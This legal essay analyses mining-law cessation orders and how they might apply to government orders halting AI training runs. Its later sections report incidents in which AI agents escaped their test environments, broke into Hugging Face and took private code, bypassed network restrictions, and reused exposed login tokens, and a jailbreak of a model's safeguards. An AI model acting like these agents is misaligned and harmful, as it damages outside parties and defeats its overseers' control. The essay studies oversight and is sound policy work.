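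The trial court's 1983 injunctions in *Jaward* and a related suit protected only mines that had state permits and were causing no environmental harm. The court reasoned that strict state controls would still apply to those mines, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. It refused Virginia's request to protect every mine that claimed the state exemption.

The Fourth Circuit ended the injunctions on 25 May 1984 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Virginia ex rel. Virginia Dep't of Conservation & Economic Dev. v. Watt*, 1984). Judge Hall told the trial court to dismiss the suits because it had no jurisdiction (*Com. of Va. v. Watt*, 1984). The companies were formally contesting orders against particular mines, but they argued that OSM's national regulations were invalid. The Act requires such challenges to be filed in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., normally within sixty days of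 the rule. The Fourth Circuit therefore didn't decide who was right about the two acres.

The Supreme Court agreed to review the case on 5 November 1984. It dismissed the writ on 26 January 1985 (*Virginia ex rel. Department of Conservation and Economic Development v. Clark*, 1985). The dismissal did not decide the merits, and it left the Fourth Circuit's ruling in place.

The ruling soon affected another company, Clinchfield Coal. A trial court had blocked a notice of violation against Clinchfield because the court thought the underlying regulation exceeded the Secretary's powers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (1986) held that the trial court had no jurisdiction to consider that argument.

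These cases make it harder to challenge an individual order, at least in the Fourth Circuit. A company can argue in its local court that the inspector misread the regulation or the facts, but not that the regulation itself is invalid. The sixty-day deadline for challenging the regulation may have passed years before an inspector visited the company's mine, although the Act allows a later challenge based solely on new grounds. The advantage is that one court decides whether a national rule is valid, so courts in Kentucky and Virginia don't reach different answers.

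Constitutional objections to a single order are harder to raise. Williams had let the original plaintiffs skip the department's review because its judges can't decide constitutional questions, but those plaintiffs were attacking the Act itself. A company that challenges only its own closure will usually have to go through the department first, as Mullins Coal found in 1985, even if its main argument is one the department can't accept.

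### Whether the government must pay

Whether the government owes compensation is a separate question from whether the closure was lawful. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and courts sometimes treat a severe restriction on using property as a taking. Marshall left operators free to bring such claims about particular land, but he noted in footnote 40 that a taking would be unconstitutional only if the owner had no way to get compensation. So a company that proves a taking can expect to be paid, but it may still be barred from mining.

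M & J Coal tested this with an order based on imminent danger. The company mined under Marion County, West Virginia, and planned to remove many of the coal pillars that earlier operators had left to hold up the ground. Landowners had sold the coal between 1904 and 1920, and some of their deeds let the buyer mine without paying for damage to the surface. M & J invested about $500,000 and expected to earn $400,000 a year.

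In the spring of 1986 the ground began to sink. One resident, Joseph Tarley, reported that the needle on his gas meter was "spinning wildly." His gas line had snapped, his water line had broken, the electric wires to his house had stretched tight, and a neighbor's dog had fallen into a crack and died.

OSM asked the state to act. State officials declined because they believed M & J was complying with state law, and that same day, 25 April, they had approved its plan for controlling the sinking. OSM issued an immediate cessation order anyway, according to the government's account in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Days, Schiffer and colleagues, 1995).

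Five days later M & J offered to leave more coal under roads, streams and a power pole, and to protect occupied houses. OSM lifted the order once the company agreed to these changes. An administrative law judge upheld the order in 1988 and wrote that OSM would have been "grossly remiss" not to issue it. The appeals board agreed in 1990, and M & J did not take the matter to court.

Instead, the company sued in 1992 for compensation for the coal that the revised plan had forced it to leave underground, not for the five idle days. It put the coal at 99,700 tons and the lost profit at $580,000. On appeal it raised the claim to about $625,000, plus $380,000 in interest. The mine had meanwhile made a profit of about $692,000.

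The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most claims for compensation from the federal government, ruled against M & J. In *M & J Coal Company v. United States*, Judge Lourie (1995) held that the company had never acquired a right to mine in a way that endangered the public. The court would have weighed the company's economic loss, its reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action only if the company had owned the right it accused the government of taking.

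Neither the old deeds nor the state permit helped M & J. A landowner can give up protection for his own house, but not the safety of everyone else. The Act was already in force when M & J and its partner acquired their rights, so they should have known that federal inspectors could stop dangerous mining.

M & J relied on *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), in which the Supreme Court found a taking when a state stopped a company from undermining houses. Lourie answered that *Mahon* concerned damage to a single private house, not personal safety, while OSM had acted to protect the public.

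This is a convincing reason not to pay a company for stopping something dangerous. Otherwise the public would have to buy its own safety from whoever was threatening it. It also helps with a question that Marshall's opinion left unclear, whether OSM can close a mine that has broken no rule. The state thought M & J was obeying its law, and the Federal Circuit still treated the danger as enough to defeat the claim. (M & J was not a perfectly law-abiding company, since it had begun mining before it had a permit.)

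The reasoning helps the government less when the inspector was wrong. Lourie took it as settled that the danger was real, because M & J had not appealed the board's decision and could not reopen it in a suit for money. Paramount had won its administrative case, so it could argue that it had the right to mine as it did and that the government had stopped it by mistake.

A court would then probably have to weigh the loss. The government could argue that a short closure is an ordinary risk of a regulated business, and that the owner kept the mine and most of its coal. Paramount could reply that it had permanently lost some of its coal. *M & J Coal* doesn't settle which argument should win, so it doesn't establish that the government never has to pay for an emergency closure.

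The Federal Circuit has also rejected a takings claim where the danger was to water, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Rith Energy, Inc. v. United States* (2001). The Interior Department suspended a company's permits in Tennessee after concluding that acid from the mine could pollute groundwater, and the company lost the use of most of the coal in its leases.

Owners have won when the Act itself stopped them from mining a deposit. In *Whitney Benefits*, the Federal Circuit upheld an award of $60 million plus interest for coal under an alluvial valley floor, which is flat land built up from stream deposits. Congress had banned surface mining there, and the Environmental Law Reporter's *Whitney Benefits, Inc. v. United States* (1991) summarizes the court's view that even applying for a permit would have been futile. Judge Markey traced the taking to the passage of the Act, not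 to anything an inspector did. The award therefore gives little support to a company that an inspector has closed over a particular danger, but it does show that the government sometimes has to pay even when it acts to protect the environment.

### Penalties for the violation and for disobeying

A company under a cessation order also faces penalties. When Williams wrote, the Secretary could impose up to $5,000 for each violation and count each day as a separate violation, and had to impose a penalty if the violation had led to a cessation order. Williams calculated that a company could owe $150,000 after 30 days, before any hearing.

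To contest the penalty, the company had to pay the proposed amount into an escrow account. If it didn't pay, it gave up its right to dispute the amount or the violation. A company that kept mining despite the order committed a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Williams objected that a court could convict someone for disobeying an order that only the inspector had examined.

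His best example involved a notice of violation, not a closure order. In July 1978 an inspector cited the Black Creek Mining Company for piling waste rock on a ledge left by earlier mining, with a penalty of $1,400. The company had nowhere else to put the rock, so it stopped work to avoid further penalties. It won its appeal in December, but by then the lender had repossessed its equipment. Black Creek went out of business, lost $300,000 and laid off its six employees.

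Williams blocked the penalty provisions, and the Supreme Court reversed him without deciding whether the provisions were fair. Marshall called the challenge premature because none of the plaintiffs claimed OSM had assessed a penalty against them. He didn't mention Black Creek, perhaps because it wasn't one of the plaintiffs. He noted that no penalty became final until the company had been offered a hearing, and that a company that won would get its money back with interest.

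The refund makes the escrow rule easier to defend than the closure orders. Returning $5,000 with interest puts the company roughly back where it started, unless it couldn't raise the money in the first place. The government has no similar way to give back a month of lost production.

*Star Coal*, the Iowa case that the Supreme Court sent back for reconsideration, also involved the escrow rule. A Department of Justice bulletin (1981) lists *Watt v. Star Coal* under a heading that states that the rule "does not violate" the Fifth Amendment. If the heading refers to the Supreme Court's order, it is overstated, because an order to reconsider does not decide whether a law is valid, and *Hodel* had left the penalty question undecided.

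*Hodel* also leaves open whether a company charged with a crime for disobeying an order can defend itself by proving that the order was wrong. One sensible reason to make companies obey first is that an operator who is sure his dam is safe may be mistaken. But Marshall's reasoning was about "only property rights," so it doesn't fully cover a case where someone could go to prison for disobeying a mistaken order.

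### Too many closures or too few

The four immediate orders that Williams described all turned out badly for OSM. They are weak evidence of overuse, because the coal companies were trying to prove abuse and had no reason to present the orders that inspectors got right.

In the M & J case, by contrast, state officials knew that the ground was sinking and declined to act, so the mine closed only because a resident called OSM. Even the revised plan didn't stop the damage. Over the next four years, cracks opened on other properties and the town of Worthington's water tank sank, as did part of a road that carried about 4,500 vehicles a day. Lourie doesn't mention a second closure or say that the later damage met the Act's definition of imminent danger, but a town that might lose its water for fighting fires had a fair reason to want another inspection.

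Court cases are a poor guide to which mistake is more common. A company that loses $175,000 to a bad order has a reason to hire a lawyer, and its losses appear in the judge's opinion. When an inspector wrongly leaves a mine open and nothing terrible happens, the people living nearby may never learn of the mistake.

Orders can also fail because companies don't obey them. M & J changed its plan within five days, but the Lexington Coal Company still hadn't fixed its problems months after receiving cessation orders. Lexington's orders came after missed deadlines, so its case doesn't show how companies respond when an inspector finds an imminent danger.

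Judging the program fairly would require the number of immediate orders OSM issued each year, the number it withdrew or lost on review, and the number that operators ignored, as well as an estimate of the dangers that inspectors missed. The court opinions give a few examples of each kind of failure, but no national totals. These examples don't show whether inspectors closed too many mines or too few, and they fall well short of the pattern that footnote 46 would require.

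## Whether stopping an AI training run fits the ruling's reasoning

*Hodel* could be useful to a government that wanted to stop a training run, because it concerns a continuing industrial operation. Most of the Supreme Court's older emergency cases concern seized goods, such as poultry or vitamins, and others concern one person's license. A mine has expensive machines and monthly bills, and an inspector who closes it stops the work but leaves the owner in possession of everything. An order against a training run would have much the same effect, since the developer would keep its chips, its data and the half-trained model but couldn't continue training.

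The purpose would be similar too. Congress wanted inspectors to prevent the next Buffalo Creek, not to punish someone for it afterwards.

Other cases are less similar. *Fahey* also involved a whole business, but one that stayed open, while *Air East* came from a lower court and concerned a government certificate. *Hodel* is therefore probably the closest Supreme Court precedent, though the closest precedent may still be a poor fit. Its reasoning would fully support an AI halt order only if all of these were true:

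1. The run threatens public safety.
2. The harm would probably come before the developer could fix the problem or a judge could hold a hearing.
3. The law sets a standard that an inspector can apply.
4. An inspector has found facts about this particular run that meet the standard.
5. The order takes away only property.
6. Congress has authorized the order.
7. The developer gets a prompt hearing afterwards.

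### The incidents of July and September 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, help test these conditions. Both involved agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but on 8 July they reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Nobody had told them to attack the company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they were trying to solve the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

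The second incident happened during training. On 20 September, an agent with a search task was meant to have no access to the live internet, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

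### Whether the public is in danger

The July agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test, which would be a serious crime if a person did it. Agents that can do this might also be able to break into a hospital or a water company, and people could die as a result.

*Governing AI R&D* (2025), by Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, examines how American courts might treat limits on AI development. Mark was a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than diseased food, which the Supreme Court considered dangerous enough to let officials act before a hearing.

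A developer could answer that nobody was hurt. The Surface Mining Act's definition of danger to the public requires "substantial physical harm" to people, and the agents harmed a company's computer systems. The hospital is hypothetical, whereas the flood at Buffalo Creek happened. Mark and Scher themselves wrote in September 2025 that there had been no demonstration of AI destruction. They thought some courts might find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract, and that the risk of AI helping someone make biological weapons would be easier to argue.

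The July attack makes the first of those concessions out of date, at least for damage to computers. The government also doesn't need a past disaster to defend a law against a facial challenge, and the emergency exception covers important interests other than saving lives. An order against agents that were attacking outside computers would probably meet this condition. An order based only on a general prediction that advanced AI could kill a great many people would be much harder to justify, because that prediction is little evidence about the particular run.

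### Danger during training and danger after release

Some dangers arise only when other people can use a model. For example, a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon can't do so while only the developer has access to it. In such a case, the government could forbid the release and let training continue until a judge had heard both sides. The developer could cite *Good*, the 1993 case about the seized house, in which the Court expected the government to show that milder measures wouldn't work.

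The government could reply that a release may be irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, anyone can copy them and nobody can get every copy back. This is a reason to forbid publication quickly, but it justifies stopping the training only if there is also a real chance that someone will steal the model or that further training will make it harder to control.

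When agents act outside their environment, the danger comes before any release. On 13 May 2026, in a training experiment at OpenAI, an agent used someone else's exposed login token to search for a file at Hugging Face. A ban on release would not have prevented either that or the escape on 20 September.

However, the July attack came from agents in evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, so an order that covered only training would not have stopped it. The order would also have had to cover testing and tool use, much as a mine inspector can close the washing plant along with the digging if both feed a dangerous dam. Even an order covering all of OpenAI's own work might miss outside testers. OpenAI says that during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, its GPT-5.6 Sol model registered accounts with outside internet services and reused a token that another lab's agent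 had left publicly accessible. The institute considered the model's actions unsanctioned.

Training may still have contributed to the July attack. Some of the agents in it used an internal research model that had trained while agents had an unintended message board and a way onto the internet. Training strengthens whatever behavior helps a model complete its tasks, so it may have taught this model to look for ways out. That is an inference from the dates. If it is right, each extra day of training could make such a model harder to contain.

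### Whether there was time for a hearing

Suppose a federal inspector had been at OpenAI on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported unusual network activity. OpenAI's responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

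Under the mining definitions, the inspector would compare the time before the harm with the time needed for a repair. OpenAI made its repairs on 5 and 6 July, after the agents had crashed the service, so an inspector might have thought two days was enough for a repair. By that measure, harm two weeks away would not have been imminent.

But the repair wasn't enough. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. An inspector would therefore have to count the time needed to check that a repair works, which may be much longer than the repair itself takes. It is harder to establish that a capable agent won't find another way out than to check a repaired dam for new seepage.

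Two weeks would also have been plenty of time for a hearing. Judge Williams thought a court could hear a mining case on two hours' notice, and he could have made the same argument about the warning signs in June. By 11 July that argument would have been much weaker, because the agents were already breaking into another company and waiting for a hearing would have given them more time.

The September case is closer. OpenAI needed about two and a half hours to stop its own run, so a judge who heard the case on two hours' notice might have been nearly as fast. But the agent could have kept sending messages during the hearing, and a more dangerous agent could do a lot of harm in two hours. The argument for acting before a hearing is strong when agents are already outside their environment, and much weaker when there is only a warning sign that a judge could consider the same day.

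### What standard an inspector could apply

A mine inspector can ask whether a rational person would sleep below a leaking dam while the company repairs it. That test is hard to adapt to AI, partly because the people at risk don't all live in one place. Engineers also have long experience with leaking dams, but nobody can look at a half-trained model's weights and calculate the chance that it will attack someone next week. Mark and Scher note that even the researchers who study the inside of these models largely don't understand how they work.

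A law against training "dangerous" models would therefore leave each inspector to rely on personal judgment, which is what Williams complained about. Congress could instead stop every run above a fixed size, which would be objective but a poor guide to danger. According to OpenAI's summary of the incident, the internal model that mainly drove the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also took part in the attack, but a size limit would have stopped any other run of that scale too, even if its agents stayed where they were supposed to.

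A standard based on behavior looks more promising. For example, the law could require a stop when agents have gained, or can reasonably be expected to gain, unauthorized access to outside computers and the developer can't block them before they cause serious harm. The inspector would then have to identify an event, its likely victim and how long a repair would take, much as under the mining Act.

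The developer's safety case, its written argument that the run is safe, could help an inspector. OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An inspector wouldn't need to know anything about the model's weights to see that the first assumption had failed.

But a failed assumption doesn't prove that serious harm is coming. The September agent asked a chatbot some questions, and an inspector would still have had to judge what it might do next. Experts can get this wrong. OpenAI's staff had direct access to the system on 27 June and still advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other warnings that the company missed or didn't act on.

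The standard would also have to keep up with the technology. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, usually 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for review of the final version. These steps could take a total of 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. The exemption would save time, but outsiders would lose a chance to point out vague wording before an inspector relies on it.

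Since courts have accepted looser definitions than the mining Act's, a standard based on a model's behavior could probably be specific enough. A standard based on what a model might become able to do would be easier to challenge, unless it named particular tests and results.

### How an inspector would learn the facts

An AI inspector would have better evidence than a mine inspector in one respect. Computers can keep a record of what agents did and when, while seepage on the day of an order may leave little trace by the time of the hearing. OpenAI's technical report reconstructs events going back to May, often dating them to the day.

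But somebody has to look at the records in time. OpenAI didn't notice the July activity until six days after the attack ended. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't tell it until 20 July that OpenAI's agents were connected to the attack. Until then, Hugging Face might not have known which company to report, which would have put it in a worse position than a family below a leaking dam, who can see whose dam it is.

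An inspector would also need a legal right to see the records. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July for their published analysis of the attack. That period excluded the training runs in May and the decision of 27 June. If a mining company let a federal inspector see only one week of a dam's history, the inspector would have trouble deciding whether the leak was getting worse.

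Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told the magazine that existing transparency laws wouldn't cover them, and he wanted Congress or the states to expand those laws.

A government could try to act on news reports or a company's own account. Courts such as the Second Circuit in *Catanzaro* require only "competent evidence" of an emergency, and a developer's admission that its agents had escaped would surely count. But that admission may come too late. OpenAI published its full technical report more than a month after the attack, when an order to stop it would have been pointless. A law that let inspectors stop a run, but gave them no right to enter and did not require prompt reports from the developer, would meet this condition only by luck.

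### Property and free speech

Marshall's reasoning applied "where only property rights are concerned." To challenge a stop order on due process grounds, a developer must first have some property interest to protect. It could then argue that the order also restricts speech, which would put the case outside *Hodel*'s reasoning.

Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in developing a model that doesn't exist yet. They rely on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university didn't renew it. He needed "a legitimate claim of entitlement," not just the hope of another year. They admit that a developer's spending before training could create an expectation that it may continue, so they want any licensing law to define exactly when the entitlement begins. They also suggest that licenses should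 lapse unless the developer renews them in time.

This analysis fits a license that the government hasn't yet granted better than a run that is already under way. Once a run has started, the developer is using chips it owns or has rented, under contracts it has signed, and it may not have needed a license to begin. The Supreme Court treated closing a mine as depriving the operator of a significant property interest, and a court would probably treat shutting down a running data center the same way. The government would do better to concede the point and argue that the emergency justified acting before a hearing.

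If the developer did have a license, Mark and Scher would normally expect a hearing before the government took it away. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) required Georgia to hold one before suspending an uninsured driver's license after an accident. Mark and Scher think a court would probably make an exception if a model posed an imminent danger to the public. They base this on older cases about diseased food, tax collection and property seized in wartime. They don't cite *Hodel*, which would strengthen their argument because it allowed officials to stop a whole operation.

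The speech question is harder. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare the weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. They say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, a case about encryption software. *Bernstein* doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

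If Mark and Scher are right, an order that stops a computation but lets the engineers publish their methods would mostly avoid the problem. The developer could object that a language model's whole function is to produce language. The skyscraper in Mark and Scher's comparison has structural parts that express nothing, but it may be impossible to separate a language model's working parts from its expressive ones. Mark and Scher also accept that the First Amendment probably protects what people write with these models. Stopping the training would prevent people from ever using this model.

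How strictly a court reviewed the order would then depend on the government's reason for it. If the government stopped a run because agents were breaking into computers, it would be regulating conduct, even if the agents also produced text. A court would probably ask only whether the order was substantially related to an important interest. But if the government stopped a run because the model might explain how to make a pathogen, the developer could argue that the order targeted the content of speech. The government would then have to show that it had a compelling interest and that the order was narrowly tailored.

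A free-speech claim could also make it risky to copy the mining Act's hearings. According to Mark and Scher, a licensing system that restricts speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. But in a formal mining review, the company has to persuade the judge that the order was wrong. Congress could reduce this risk by making the government prove the danger at the later hearing. This would reduce safety only slightly, since the run would stay stopped until the judge decided.

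### Who could authorize the order

The Virginia companies argued that Congress had no right to tell inspectors to close dangerous mines, but they didn't dispute that it had done so. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Act followed "six years of the most thorough legislative consideration," including long hearings in both houses. *Hodel* therefore explains when an official may use a power that Congress has granted, but doesn't itself grant that power.

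Mark and Scher argued in September 2025 that no federal agency had authority to restrict frontier AI development in general. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court relied on in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Private investors put more than $100 billion into AI in 2024, so Mark and Scher had no doubt that the doctrine would apply. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers.

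The best candidate among existing laws for stopping a training run is probably the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct industry to meet the needs of national defense. An earlier executive order on AI relied on it, and nobody had challenged that order in court before the government revoked it. But Mark and Scher point out that the statute is meant to secure supplies, not restrict them. The President might be able to make a data center serve the military first, but ordering a developer to stop its own run would go well beyond that.

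In *Hodel*, a statute described the danger, named the official and required the order. The ruling therefore does not support an emergency order that the President issues without such a statute. Supporters of emergency orders might argue that a court would hesitate to block the President while agents were attacking a power station, and they may well be right about how judges would act under pressure. Congress could write the necessary provisions in a few sentences. Without them, the developer could win without disputing the danger.

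### A hearing within days

Congress could easily copy the mining Act's timetable, with a ruling on temporary relief within five days and a decision on the order within 30. A large AI developer could use these hearings better than a five-man strip mine could, because it has lawyers, its engineers already know the system, and no one has to visit a site to examine the evidence.

An AI developer may find it much harder than a dam owner to benefit from the hearing. The owner of a sound dam can get temporary relief by proving that it is sound. The developer can show that it has closed one gap in its network, but the July agents found a second flaw days after OpenAI had closed the first. If the law required proof that a model would never escape again, even a prompt hearing would be almost useless to the developer.

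One solution is to let the judge consider narrower requests. The developer might ask to resume training without tools or network access, as a mining company might ask to reopen a hillside that has nothing to do with the dam. The law could also define abatement. After the September incident, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the agent's access. An expert could test those within a few days. With rules like these, the later hearing could be as useful to an AI developer as to a mining company.

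### What a five-day stop would cost

Suppose the government stops a run for five days while the developer waits for a ruling on temporary relief. The run uses 50,000 chips, and each costs $2 an hour to rent and operate. These figures are invented to show the calculation. The run costs $100,000 an hour, or $2.4 million a day, so five idle days cost $12 million.

The developer would lose little of the work already done. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can restart from the latest one. If this developer saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop destroys at most an hour's work, worth $100,000. If restarting takes another day, the total comes to about $14.5 million.

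This is a large sum, but the loss is less permanent than the one Paramount suffered when its pits flooded during a mistaken closure. Saved weights don't deteriorate while the machines are idle. The developer may also be able to use the chips for something else, unless the order covers all work with its most capable models.

Delay could harm a developer beyond the expense of idle chips. A five-day stop would make a 90-day run finish about 6 percent late, and a rival might release its model first. The stop could be much worse for a small developer. If it had rented the chips for exactly 90 days and needed them for 88, the run would be three days short. The developer would have to find new chips at short notice or give up, much as a small mine operator might lose his equipment to the lender.

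The developer loses much more if it can't use the checkpoint. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident, even though the training had correctly penalized what the agent did. If the developer in the example abandoned its model after 60 days, it would lose $144 million of computing. A short emergency order shouldn't cause that loss by itself. Permanently forbidding a model would be more like revoking a mining permit, which the Surface Mining Act allows only after a hearing.

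### Voluntary pauses

OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop training. The September pause covered all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the second time in three months that the company had halted development. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

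Shorter or narrower pauses are also possible. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of problems with another model, which the company had trained to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI says it paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, improved the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

These pauses make it hard for a large developer to claim that any interruption would ruin it, but they don't show that an order would be harmless. A company that pauses voluntarily chooses when to stop, what to leave running and when to restart. Under an order, an official makes those choices and may get them wrong, and the developer may have to stay idle while its rivals continue. Voluntary pauses also aren't evidence of what due process requires, because the government owes a company no hearing when the company itself decides to stop.

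A developer could cite its record of pausing to argue against an order. If it will stop when asked, the government has a milder option than an order. Companies have also made written commitments to pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a version that covered three developers, found that their policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. But the companies could change those policies.

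The dates of OpenAI's decisions are the better reply. In June its staff thought the run could continue, and two weeks later its agents attacked another company. In September it stopped the affected run within hours but didn't pause the rest of its most capable models until about five days later. It may have had good reasons for waiting, but the outsiders its agents might have harmed had no say in the decision. Mining companies could also close a dangerous mine whenever they wanted, but Congress still gave inspectors the power to order it closed.

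## How AI stop orders used, enacted or proposed compare with cessation orders

The US government has already made an AI developer take models offline without a hearing. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and the order stayed in force for 18 days.

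The order restricted access to finished models, so it isn't an example of a government stopping a training run. But it shows how officials used an emergency power against an AI company when no law like the Surface Mining Act set the procedure.

### A letter about exports

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned senior officials that his company's researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable, according to media reports collected by Nolan (2026) in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*.

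The Commerce Department responded with an "is informed" letter. Under export law, the department can use such a letter to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department normally keeps the letter private. The department has often used these letters to control sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model.

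Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before it gave either model to any other country or to any "foreign person," including one living in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. A license requirement lets the company apply for permission, but like a stop order, it makes the company stop until it gets that permission.

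Lutnick's order didn't mention American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by disabling both models for everyone. Like some mine closures, the order was written to be partial, but its immediate deadline led to a total shutdown. A few days' grace might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, though foreign users would have kept their access during that time.

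"Foreign persons" also included many of Anthropic's own employees. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that controls on employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. OSM's rules avoid this mistake because they normally require protective work to continue during a closure.

### Whether the order was in writing

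Some early accounts of the order contradict each other. A law firm's commentary, Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch*, states that Anthropic received only verbal notice and that "there was no written order." This is wrong. Reporters at Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies of Lutnick's letter, dated 12 June, and Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

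The confusion probably came from Anthropic's first public account, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it had received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a way around Fable's safeguards. The directive itself was in writing.

Press accounts also differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. The Bloomberg story, published in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reports he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' Karen Freifeld and David Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, report that he wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

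Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick named the legal ground for the order, an "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence, but didn't describe the facts behind it. According to the Harvard Law Review, he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A mining order written this way would be defective because it wouldn't describe the dangerous condition or the remedy. Those details let the company start repairs and give a judge something to check. Anthropic had to work out from conversations what the government wanted fixed.

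### How much warning Anthropic had

A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had not previously told it of any national security threat.

The government's account is different. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Senior officials called the order a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. An official told reporters that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

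Both sides agree that Amodei spoke with senior officials before the letter arrived, and he argued on those calls that the bypass was narrow. They disagree about whether officials had clearly told him what the threat was. Since a source close to the company dated the government's first contact to that same Friday, Anthropic probably had several hours to respond and then a 90-minute deadline.

The government could argue that the calls were "some kind of hearing," which is all that due process ordinarily requires. They gave Anthropic more chance to respond than an operator gets when an inspector closes his mine on the spot. But an operator can see the dam for himself, whereas Anthropic was arguing about a report by another company's researchers. The people listening had also already taken a side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad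 decision. The calls are good evidence that the government considered a milder option first, but they aren't a good substitute for a hearing.

### Whether there was an emergency

The government argued that only Fable's safeguards protected the public from an unusually dangerous model. Anthropic has written that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, and he compared the results to a working cyber weapon. Officials told reporters that no other model on the market had reached that level of capability. They reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, although it was unclear what evidence they had.

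Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It said outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible yet, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

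More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

These tests come from the company whose product was at stake, but anyone with access to the other models can repeat them. They make it unlikely that the results in Amazon's report put the public in much greater danger. They don't fully resolve the government's concern, because it can reasonably worry that a method that unlocks something harmless today might lead somebody to one that unlocks more.

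That worry would justify a closer look, but under the mining definitions an immediate closure would also require some estimate of how soon the harm would come, and the government never published one. If officials had evidence that a foreign group was using the bypass, delay would have been dangerous, and the argument for acting before a hearing would have been strong. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

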